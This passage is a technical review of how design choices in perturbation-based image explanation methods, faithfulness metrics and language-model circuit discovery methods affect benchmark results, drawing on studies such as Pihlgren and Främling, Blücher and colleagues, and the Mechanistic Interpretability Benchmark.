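With 50 copies, the scoring rule accounts for all of RISE's advantage, and random sampling hurts on average. The regression is probably the reason. SHAP and LIME have to estimate 49 coefficients and an intercept, so 50 random copies give them one equation per unknown and no way to average out noise. Both drop to 6.8, while RISE and PDA, which only take averages, score 16.0. Weighting the equations makes no difference when the regression can satisfy all of them exactly, which would explain why SHAP and LIME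 tie.

All five rules tie at 13.3 when only one segment is hidden at a time, and at 14.9 when only one is visible. Pihlgren and Främling point out that CIU, PDA and RISE must give the same ranking in these conditions, and that the two regressions also converge on a common ranking. The near-tie at the largest random sample (25.6 for RISE and PDA, 25.8 for LIME) is also close to mathematically necessary, because random sampling approaches the balanced case, in which those three rules rank identically. The finding that scoring matters little therefore holds in these conditions, but part of it was predictable without running a model.

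### Segmentation and spreading

A second table from the study averages over sampling methods and sample sizes. These are the SRG scores with Gaussian smoothing:

| Segmentation | Scores per | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Segment | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 15.08 |
| Grid | Pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 16.95 |
| SLIC | Segment | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 17.50 |
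| SLIC | Pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.23 |

The main effect is 1.85 points for superpixels and 1.3 points for per-pixel scores. The interaction is about −1.1, since per-pixel scores add 1.9 points on the grid but only 0.7 with superpixels. Pihlgren and Främling suggest that superpixels already have better boundaries, which leaves less for the smoothing to improve. On the grid, bilinear and Gaussian smoothing give nearly the same scores.

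Both segmentations aim for 49 segments, so this comparison largely avoids the problem in the document study by Telnoff and colleagues, where the better regions also differed in number. Superpixels help every rule here, which casts doubt on Petsiuk and colleagues' explanation that RISE beat LIME because superpixels produce inferior maps. With equal sampling, the combination closest to LIME (superpixels, one score per segment, linear coefficients) and the one closest to RISE (bilinear grid, per-pixel scores, averages) reach almost the same result, 17.4 and 17.6. RISE's use of 8,000 copies against LIME's 1,000 is a more likely source of the original gap, although the two studies scored their maps differently.

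Averaged over the other factors, RISE scoring reaches 17.3, LIME 16.5, SHAP 16.3 and PDA 16.2. This range of 1.1 points is smaller than the effect of segmentation but only slightly smaller than the effect of per-pixel scores, and it comes from a few unusual settings. RISE leads LIME and SHAP only because their regressions fail with 50 random copies. Without that setting, LIME would average 17.9, SHAP 17.7 and RISE 17.5.

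RISE's lead over PDA comes entirely from entropic sampling with 400 or more copies. The two rules tie under random sampling at every size, even 50, which counts against Pihlgren and Främling's suggestion that PDA's average is less stable when samples are limited. The order in which entropic sampling generates copies is a better explanation. With 400 copies, it covers only some of the possible pairs of segments. Segments that appear in many of these pairs are hidden mostly in nearly intact images, which raises $H_s$ and lowers their PDA score whatever the model relies on. PDA does worse with 400 entropic copies (9.0) than with 50 (13.3).

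CIU's scores can mislead because some combinations are missing. It has the lowest scores in every row of the study's full table, for example 16.8 with superpixels and per-pixel scores. But Pihlgren and Främling ran it only with one segment hidden or visible at a time, and under that sampling every rule does poorly and all five tie. Its low average reflects the sampling methods it was paired with and is not evidence against its formula.

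### What the experiment could not separate

Every pipeline in the study hides segments with soft-edged masks. The experiment therefore tests the effect of using these masks to spread scores over pixels, but not the effect of using them to alter the model's input. An earlier version was titled *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024), which attributes the improvement to the soft edges. Testing that claim would have required a comparison with hard-edged masks. The later title emphasizes segmentation and smoothing instead, though the results are the same.

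The original RISE also shifts each mask by a random number of pixels, which it can do because it scores pixels directly rather than scoring segments first. Pihlgren and Främling left the shift out of their version of RISE because the other rules cannot use it. Their SHAP may also differ from the original, since the formula they print multiplies the outputs and the segment indicators by $\pi$ but leaves the intercept unscaled, whereas Lundberg and Lee weight the squared error.

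The colour of the hidden segments stayed fixed at the ImageNet mean. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, show that the effect of this choice depends on the segmentation. They tested eight ways of colouring the hidden segments at each of six segment counts, from 5 to 40, on 100 ImageNet images. Filling each segment with its own mean colour, as LIME does, removed less information than any other option, and the difference grew with the number of segments because small segments are nearly uniform. For one photograph of an Eskimo dog, the classifier's confidence fell from 83% to 77% when they covered all segments but one in this way, and to 9% when they used black.

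The tables contain averages over the remaining settings, so a cell such as 25.6 combines results from three networks, three kinds of segments and both ways of spreading. The largest sample size also differs between networks. Pihlgren and Främling published the complete data, which would allow a finer analysis. All three networks are older convolutional classifiers, so the results may not apply to vision transformers. The single metric is fairly coarse because each step covers a ninth of the image, or more than five grid cells. Pihlgren and Främling add that nobody knows whether a higher SRG makes an explanation more useful to people.

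Other benchmarks have found much larger differences between perturbation methods. With 25 superpixels on ResNet50, Blücher and colleagues measured an SRG of 0.47 for Shapley values, 0.33 for PredDiff and 0.25 for ArchAttribute, using the same fill for all three. PredDiff hides one segment at a time, ArchAttribute shows one at a time, and Shapley values average over many combinations. The methods therefore differ in both sampling and scoring, and Pihlgren and Främling's results suggest that sampling could explain much of the gap.

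### A wider framework for removal methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, divide explanation methods along different lines. They describe 26 methods by three choices: how to remove features from the input, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. Some examples:

| Method | Feature removal | Model behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
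| Occlusion | Set to zero | Prediction | Effect of removing one feature |
| RISE | Set to zero | Prediction | Mean when included |
| LIME for images | Default values | Prediction | Linear model |
| Kernel SHAP | Average over values from other examples | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Average over values from other examples | Loss over the dataset | Effect of removing one feature |
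| SAGE | Average over values likely given the other features | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |

The framework makes it easy to find methods that differ in one choice and to invent new ones from untried combinations, but it leaves out much of the pipeline. Their shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), treats occlusion, LIME for images and RISE as differing only in the summary. The three choices don't include segmentation, smoothing or the sampling of copies, the components that mattered most in Pihlgren and Främling's study.

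Covert and colleagues compared 80 methods, 68 of them new, by combining each of five or six ways of removing features with each of five ways of summarising their influence. They used three datasets and explained a different model behaviour on each: the prediction for census records, the loss on one example for handwritten digits from MNIST, and the loss over the dataset for gene activity in breast tumours. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the data.

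On the digits, removal and summary interacted strongly. One kind of removal replaces missing pixels with values from other images. Another uses a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the original's predictions from incomplete inputs. Covert and colleagues removed the most important pixels of 100 digits and measured the average loss, where a higher loss means a better explanation. To evaluate the incomplete digits, they used a separate model trained on inputs with missing pixels. Four of their 25 combinations form a two-by-two design:

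| | Effect of removing one pixel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other images | 1.054 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate model | 0.300 | 3.728 |

With Shapley values, the surrogate gives the best result of all 25 combinations. With single-pixel removal, it does worse than any other way of replacing pixels. Covert and colleagues suggest that strong correlations between pixels are to blame. A surrogate can infer one missing pixel from its neighbours, so removing it changes almost nothing and the resulting map is mostly noise. Shapley values also consider copies in which the neighbours are missing. A study that tested the surrogate only with single-pixel removal would have rejected half of the best combination. (The evaluation somewhat favours the surrogate, because both models learn to predict from incomplete inputs.)

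For the tumours, they trained new classifiers on the top 1 to 20 genes from each explanation. The surrogate with Shapley values again did best, and RISE's summary did about as well.

RISE's summary seemed more unusual on the census data, where its scores for 256 people were much further from those of the other four summaries than those four were from one another. The dog example suggests that this is because RISE adds a large constant to every score, which changes distances but not rankings. On the digits, RISE's rankings often did about as well as those from Shapley values. They also did better than those from Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations with equal weight. RISE and Banzhaf values must rank features identically when calculated exactly with every combination equally likely, so the difference between them must come from the choice of combinations or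 from estimation error. Sampling affected the results here too, although the framework treats it as part of the summary.

The two studies support different conclusions about the scoring rule because they held different components fixed. Pihlgren and Främling found small differences between rules when they covered every segment with the same colour. Covert and colleagues found that the summary matters far more with a surrogate than with simpler ways of removing features. Shapley values beat single-pixel removal by 0.7 when removed features were replaced with values from other images, and by 3.4 with the surrogate. If the same holds for photographs, the scoring rule could matter more when a pipeline removes segments more realistically. Testing this would require crossing the removal method with both sampling and scoring, which neither study did.

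## Metric settings that favour one method over another

Removing features is also a step in most faithfulness metrics. A deletion test has to put something in place of the pixels it removes, just as RISE or LIME does, so the metric is a small pipeline with settings of its own:

- the fill value that replaces removed pixels
- the order of removal, starting with the most or the least influential pixels
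- the number of pixels removed at each step
- the normalisation of the map before scoring, for example by taking absolute values
- the threshold that turns the map into a region, in tests that compare it with an object's outline

Benchmarks can be unfair even when they give every method the same settings, as they usually do. If a setting matches a choice made inside one method, that method gains an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

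### A deletion test with two fill values

Consider a model with three pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$f(x) = 6 - 6x_A + 2x_B + 4x_C$$

In the image to be explained, A is black, B is mid-grey and C is white, so the output is 11. Pixel A supports the class by being dark. The plain gradient, ranked by magnitude, removes A first, then C, then B. Input-times-gradient gives the pixels 0, 1 and 4, so it removes C first, then B, then A. The table shows the output after each removal, where a lower average is better:

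| Fill | Map | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Gradient | 11 | 7 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Black | Input-times-gradient | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |
| White | Gradient | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 |
| White | Input-times-gradient | 11 | 12 | 6 | 9.7 |

Input-times-gradient scores better than the gradient when the test fills removed pixels with black, but worse when it fills them with white, even though the model and the maps are the same. Filling a black pixel with black leaves it unchanged. In a linear model, input-times-gradient equals the drop in output when a pixel turns black, which is what the black-fill test measures. Integrated gradients with a white baseline would similarly be ideal for the white-fill test.

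### Eleven fills for one network

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove for linear models that the way removed pixels are filled can change which pixel ranking gets the best deletion score. When removed pixels are set to zero, methods that rank pixels by weight times value score best. These include input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, the expected change in output is half the pixel's weight, whatever its original value, so the best ranking depends only on the weights.

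The paper concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad perform best in the second case, but this looks like a sign error. The noise is never negative, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and reversing the gradient's order gives the lowest score. The main point still holds because the two fills require different rankings.

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet images. They replaced deleted pixels with 11 different fills, including black, the average colour, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion metric changed substantially with the fill. The network confidently predicted a class when shown some of the fills as whole images, so these fills add evidence as well as removing it.

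Insertion rankings were much more stable, but they may reflect which method makes the image resemble the training data fastest. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, and about 80% of the score came from images far from the training data in the network's feature space.

Their remedy is a fill computed for each network. A good fill should remove information without making the image look foreign to the network, and the existing fills that did better on one count did worse on the other. The new fill is an image that brings the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. With $h$ for the network up to that point, $r$ for the average strength of each spatial frequency in natural images, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ for the inverse Fourier transform, the method searches for the phases $\varphi$ that minimise

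$$\big\lVert h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

This fill gave a better trade-off than the others, which makes it a more sensible default but doesn't establish that its ranking of methods is right.

Picard and colleagues reject a popular alternative, in which a generative model fills in the removed region. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and the test removes that snow, the generative model may well fill the gap with more snow, and a correct map will get a poor score.

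### Order of removal

Blücher and colleagues varied the metric more systematically. They combined five fills, four segment counts from 25 to 5,000, and two training versions of ResNet50 to make 40 variants of the test. On 100 ImageNet images, they ranked the plain gradient, integrated gradients, input-times-gradient, LRP, noise-averaged versions, and a random map.

Removing the most influential segments first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first produced 23. Their opening example takes three methods and two of the fills, one copied from a random training image and one painted in by a diffusion model:

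| Fill | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | Most influential | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training image | Least influential | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most influential | LRP | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least influential | Integrated gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two rows and last in the other two. No single fill or order favours it consistently, so its rank depends on the combination of the two.

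Let $p$ be the average class probability as the test removes segments in random order. A perfect map can lower this average by at most $p$ when the most influential segments are removed first, and raise it by at most $1-p$ when the least influential are removed first. A destructive fill makes $p$ small, which leaves the first test little room to separate good maps from random ones. Consistent with this, the spread between methods correlated with $p$ at 0.88 in the first test and −0.92 in the second.

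Symmetric relevance gain, the score that Pihlgren and Främling used, subtracts one result from the other, so $p$ cancels. It reduced the number of rankings to seven, which disagreed only about neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Across the 40 versions, the variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two one-sided tests.

Picard and colleagues later tried the combined score with 10 fills and 12 methods and found the rankings still unstable. They blame the earlier study's fills, which they think removed too little information. But they also tested twice as many methods, and a longer list has more nearly tied methods that can swap places. Running the original methods with the new fills would show which change mattered.

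### When the method and the metric share a fill

The combined score does not remove the advantage of a shared fill. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with each of four fills and scored the maps with each of the same four. The table shows how much symmetric relevance gain a map lost compared with one whose fill matched the metric's:

| Fill in the metric | Method uses average colour | Method uses training image | Method uses a colour from the image | Method uses inpainting |
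|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Training image | 0.065 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| A colour from the image | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Inpainting | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0 |

Inpainting here is a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels. Matching was best in every row except the third, where it was slightly worse than the best result.

The corners of the table form a two-by-two design. Switching the method from average colour to inpainting gains 0.070 when the metric also uses inpainting, but loses 0.044 when the metric uses average colour. The main effect of the method's fill is therefore only 0.013, while the interaction is 0.114. A paper that tested inpainting with an inpainting metric could easily attribute the gain to a better way of removing features, when most of it came from using the same fill in the method and the metric.

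The advantage of matching fills is large enough to affect comparisons with other methods. Under the inpainting metric, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with inpainting and 0.40 when computed with average colour, while LRP scored 0.35. Shapley values still win with average colour, as Blücher and colleagues point out, but more than half of their original lead depended on the choice of fill. LRP has no fill to match, so it cannot benefit in this way.

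### Normalisation and thresholds

Rescaling a map by a positive constant doesn't affect a deletion test, but taking absolute values can, because it can change the order of the pixels. The effect varies widely between methods. In the same benchmark, taking absolute values raised the score for input-times-gradient from 0.05 to 0.19, but for integrated gradients only from 0.23 to 0.24. A Grad-CAM map has no negative values, so its score would stay the same.

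Thresholds matter when a metric compares the map with an outline. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested seven methods on a ResNet-18 that detects melanoma. For each of 500 photographs of skin lesions, the test scaled the map to run from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold, and divided the area they shared with the lesion by the total area covered by either. The final column integrates this overlap over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95:

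| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (integrated gradients summed over regions) | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

The abstract states that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by over 200 percentage points. The figure behind this, 235.6 points, compares integrated gradients with itself, and doesn't measure a change in rank or a gap between methods. The method's integrated score is 32.9% below its overlap at a threshold of 0.3 and 202.7% above its overlap at 0.7, and 235.6 is the distance between those two percentages. The second percentage is so large mainly because the overlap at 0.7 is only 0.020. The method's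 rank didn't change, since it came last at all three thresholds.

LIME rises from fourth place at a threshold of 0.3 to second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its overlap never changes. This suggests that its map contained only two values before the test applied any threshold. If so, someone had already chosen a cut-off for LIME, while the other methods depended on the metric's threshold.

Integrating over thresholds can still favour one method over another, because it gives every threshold equal weight, including high ones at which most maps keep only a few pixels. LIME ranks second on Aksoy's integrated score, but would rank fourth if each method used its best of the three thresholds. The score also depends on how a map's values are spread. Squaring the values would turn 0.6 into 0.36 and drop that pixel below a threshold of 0.5, without changing the pixels' ranking. Choosing a threshold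 for each method on separate images, or keeping a fixed share of the pixels, would avoid this problem.

### Searching for favourable settings

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström treated the metric's settings as something a researcher could exploit. They considered three step sizes, three fills (blurring and two kinds of noise) and two choices of normalisation, all common in the literature. For each of LRP, the gradient and Kernel SHAP, they searched these 18 combinations for the one that most favoured that method over the other two.

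On MNIST, changing only the fill changed which method won. With uniform noise, the gradient scored best at 20.23 (lower is better), ahead of Kernel SHAP at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19. With blurring, LRP scored best at 19.31, ahead of the gradient at 22.96 and Kernel SHAP at 24.87. On a collection of small chest X-rays, the search found a winning setting for each of the three methods.

Rankings on pictures of clothing and on ImageNet are less resistant to manipulation than the search results suggest. The gradient stayed first in every setting the search returned for these two collections. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging each method's rank over all the settings, so that no single choice decides the outcome, and the gradient has the worst average rank of the three methods on both collections. This is possible only if each of the other two methods beats it in some settings, which the search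 must have missed.

The average rank is harder to manipulate, but it depends on which settings go into the average. Two of the three fills here are noise, so if a method does well with noise, that result counts twice. Averaging also hides the interactions that would explain why the ranks change.

### Two broad benchmarks

A benchmark can cover many methods and metrics without varying the parts of either. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced LATEC, which combined 17 methods and 20 metrics. It covered three kinds of input, with three datasets and three networks for each. The researchers chose the methods' settings by eye for each dataset and fixed the metrics' settings in advance.

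On images, LATEC's faithfulness metrics ranked some methods very differently. A version of LRP adapted to attention came first in three tests that remove or alter pixels, but 16th of 17 in another that removes segments. Klein and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of ranks alongside the average. The spread reveals the disagreement but not which setting causes it, because the metrics differ in several settings at once.

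The more recent benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?* by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), applied 13 methods to eight networks, from ResNet-50 to several kinds of vision transformer. It used the same 1,000 images, metric settings and normalisation throughout. For Grad-CAM, it used each network's conventional layer without searching for a better one.

Klein and colleagues report that rankings usually carry over between networks, while Nishankar and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.35. These findings may not conflict, because the 0.35 is for localisation, which LATEC left out. Nishankar and colleagues' localisation test was also close to its ceiling on ResNet-50, where eight of 11 methods scored at least 0.92. Near-ties make rankings unstable even if the methods behave similarly across networks.

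That test was the pointing game, which checks whether the map's hottest pixel falls inside a target, in this case a box around the object. The boxes were so large that a random point hit them 61% of the time. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the whole map that fell inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's score on one transformer dropped from 1.00 to 0.51, and VarGrad, a gradient method, tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's earlier dominance to the box, but the new metric changes both the target and the part of the map that counts. Checking whether the hottest pixel falls inside the exact outline would separate the effects of these two changes.

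Their faithfulness correlation, which compares attribution with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, shows how a metric's settings can erase differences between methods. To save computing time, they used 20 sets per image instead of the default 100, and each set contained only 224 of about 50,000 pixels. The test found no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57). Scores for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, close to the 0.23 expected for correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. The result therefore reflects the metric at these settings more than the methods.

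Neither benchmark systematically varies the components inside a method, though each contains something close to an ablation. Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad and VarGrad to five methods and found no clear gain in faithfulness. But VarGrad did well in the retraining results of Hooker and colleagues, so the benefit of noise averaging may depend on the metric.

In the 2026 benchmark, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differ only in how they weight the channels. On a transformer with attention confined to local windows, their maps were about equally stable under small changes to the image (0.204 and 0.206, lower being better). On a transformer with global attention, Grad-CAM scored 1.94 and Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18, so the effect of the weighting depends on the network. The size of the gap is less certain, because a second implementation gave Grad-CAM 0.27 instead of 1.94. That implementation was run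 on 100 of the images and read from a slightly different point in the network.

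## Circuit discovery methods in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers also use removal to study language models, replacing the outputs of internal parts instead of pixels. They look for a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. The parts, called nodes, are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. An edge links the output of one node to the input of a later one. The 2019 language model GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges.

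A common test task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave an apple to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers usually measure the logit difference $m$, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching needs a second, counterfactual sentence, for example with the second "John" changed to "Bob". The model processes the original sentence again, but one activation takes the value it had for the counterfactual. If the activation was $a$ for the original and $a'$ for the counterfactual, its effect is the change in $m$. This requires a separate run for every node or edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

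$$\underbrace{m(a') - m(a)}_{\text{activation patching}} \;\approx\; \underbrace{(a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}}_{\text{attribution patching}}$$

Apart from the sign, this is input-times-gradient with the counterfactual as the baseline instead of zero. For an edge, $a' - a$ is the change in the sending node's output, and the gradient is taken at the receiving node's input.

Published methods differ in four components:

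- **Scoring rule:** exact activation patching, attribution patching, attribution patching with integrated gradients, or a mask learned by training.
- **Unit:** nodes, edges or neurons (here, single dimensions of a node's output).
- **Replacement value:** the counterfactual activation, the mean over many inputs, zero, or an "optimal" constant trained to do the model as little harm as possible.
- **Circuit construction:** keeping the units with the highest scores, or searching step by step.

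### Early comparisons with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the output and tries removing one edge at a time. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold, ACDC discards the edge permanently. They tested how well ACDC and two older methods recovered known circuits, and ACDC did best on three of five tasks. But ACDC scored edges, while the older methods scored nodes and counted an edge as part of the circuit whenever the nodes at both ends were important.

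The replacement values didn't match either. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this with two tiny transformers whose algorithms are known exactly. In one of them, a certain edge carries only the position of each symbol, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with zero destroys this information, but replacing it with a counterfactual value changes nothing. The reference circuit included the edge, which is correct for replacement with zeros, but all three methods searched with counterfactual values. After Miller and colleagues adapted the older methods to work on edges and corrected the reference circuits, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

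Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made a second comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They ranked all edges by attribution patching and kept the top ones. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), did best on two of three tasks, and ACDC did best on the third. They also ran ACDC with EAP's metric, so the metric alone doesn't explain the result. But the two methods still differ in both how they score edges and how they construct the circuit.

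How a method constructs the circuit matters when parts are redundant. Suppose $m = \min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on the original input and both 0 on the counterfactual. Removing either part alone has no effect, so a method that scores them separately scores both zero and may drop both. After ACDC removes one, removing the other would change $m$ from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it.

On the smallest model, Syed and colleagues also combined exact patching with EAP's way of choosing edges, so that only the scoring rule differed from EAP. They considered this to require too much compute for GPT-2 Small. EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and overestimated them about twofold, so its success doesn't come from estimating exact patching well. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved on EAP alone, so the step-by-step search seems to help.

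### Replacement values and metrics

Miller and colleagues also rescored the best-known IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had traced by hand in GPT-2 Small. The original test replaced all nodes outside the circuit with mean values, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using counterfactual values instead of means lowered it clearly for nodes but not significantly for edges. The original work defined the circuit by edges at particular word positions. Testing it that way gave a median score well over 100%, while other combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

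Even the order of averaging changes the score. The original score divides the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives much higher scores, with some sentences in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the denominator, the full model's logit difference on that sentence, is close to zero.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied how the altered sentence is made and how the effect is measured. They patched in the opposite direction, restoring original activations in a run on an altered sentence. Two attention heads in GPT-2 Small are known to work against the correct name. The table shows how many of them each combination detected:

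| Alteration of the sentence | Probability of the correct name | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the repeated name for the other one | 1 | 2 |
| Add random noise to the repeated name | 2 | 2 |

The choice of metric matters only with the swap. After a swap, the correct name has a probability of 3%, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 3 points, barely above the 2.7-point drop that was required for detection. With noise, the probability is 13%, which leaves more room for a drop.

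Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps and the logit difference. They argue that noise puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, and in one experiment noise made a helpful head look harmful. The choice of words to alter also had a large effect. Altering the repeated name revealed at most one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, while altering the two names at their first mention revealed all three with almost every technique.

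### Matched pairs in the benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests these methods on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions (MCQA), and easy and challenging school science questions (ARC). It uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, in eleven combinations of model and task. It also includes a small model with a known IOI circuit.

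The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference after replacing everything. To avoid depending on one circuit size, the benchmark measures $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful parts can outperform the whole model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises deviations in both directions and zero is best.

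Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP with integrated gradients performs best overall. Four of their methods form a two-by-two design with the replacement value fixed. These are the averages over the eleven combinations:

| Scoring rule | CMD, neurons | CMD, edges | CPR, neurons | CPR, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.394 | 0.075 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.320 | 0.068 | 0.89 | 1.56 |

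On CMD, the main effect of switching from neurons to edges is −0.285, seven times the −0.040 for integrated gradients. On CPR, the two main effects are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.47. The interaction also changes direction, with integrated gradients helping neurons more on CMD and edges more on CPR. Almost three quarters of that gain for edges on CPR comes from the IOI task.

The two halves of the table differ in how circuits are built as well as in the metric. For CPR, the benchmark builds circuits from the units with the highest signed scores, and for CMD, from those with the largest absolute scores. Scoring both kinds of circuit with both metrics would show how much of the contrast comes from the construction.

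Edges scored better than neurons on CMD in all 22 matched pairs, but not always on CPR. For Llama on MCQA, neurons had a CPR of 1.69 against 1.00 for edges, and 1.87 against 1.05 with integrated gradients. Mueller and colleagues attribute the generally poor results for nodes to how circuit size is measured, since including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Their node methods score single neurons, each of which counts for a small fraction of that. Still, keeping a node's whole output adds as much to the circuit's size as keeping all its outgoing edges, even if only one of them matters.

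The choice of replacement value affects CMD more than the use of integrated gradients does. With EAP, switching from mean to counterfactual values lowered the average CMD from 0.191 to 0.075 and improved it in every combination. Average CPR rose from 0.47 to 0.93, although mean values gave a higher CPR for IOI on Qwen (0.71 against 0.26) and Llama (0.98 against 0.85).

But the benchmark also evaluates every circuit with counterfactual values, so these methods have the same kind of advantage as an image method that shares its fill with the deletion test. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this. For the model whose circuit is known, the score measures how well a method ranks the true edges above the rest, and evaluation doesn't replace any values. Counterfactual values did worst on this score, at 0.73, compared with 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants. This is only one small model,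 but the result suggests that much of their advantage elsewhere comes from using the same kind of replacement in discovery and evaluation.

Exact patching did not reliably beat its approximation:

| Model and task | CMD, exact | CMD, EAP | CPR, exact | CPR, EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.49 | 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Qwen, MCQA | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

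Exact patching used fewer examples because it is slow, so this comparison varies both the scoring rule and the amount of data. Mueller and colleagues add that even exact effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

### Cells left empty

The table of exact patching has only three rows because the other eight combinations were too expensive. Optimal constants and the learned mask are missing from the same eight:

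- Exact patching and optimal constants take too long on larger models. The benchmark leaves out any method that takes more than a week.
- The learned mask needs more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has, even when it processes one example at a time.
- Arithmetic is missing for Qwen and Gemma with every method, because these models split numbers into single digits.

A method's average over its available results can therefore mislead, because the expensive methods have results only for the two smallest models.

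Two scoring rules, two units and three replacement values make twelve possible pipelines, six of which the benchmark does not test on any model. It uses means and optimal constants as replacement values only when scoring edges without integrated gradients, so their interactions with the other components are unknown. Circuit construction is also confounded with the scoring rule for one method, information flow routes. This method scores an edge by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input and needs a step-by-step search to build the circuit, while the other methods keep the top-scoring units.

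### Results from 2026

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ran the same two-by-two design on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and left no cells empty. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's answer towards it. These are the average CPR scores over the four models and two kinds of anchor, low and high:

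| Scoring rule | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.513 | 0.903 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.955 |

The main effect is 0.345 for edges and 0.097 for integrated gradients, so the unit again matters more. Owusu and colleagues limited faithfulness to between 0 and 1, which the original benchmark did not do, so outperforming the model did not raise a circuit's score. That may be why their results resemble the benchmark's CMD results more than its CPR results.

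The limit also affects the interaction, which is −0.09 because integrated gradients raise scores by more points for nodes than for edges. Edges had less than 0.10 left to gain, and integrated gradients closed 54% of that gap, compared with 29% of the larger gap for nodes.

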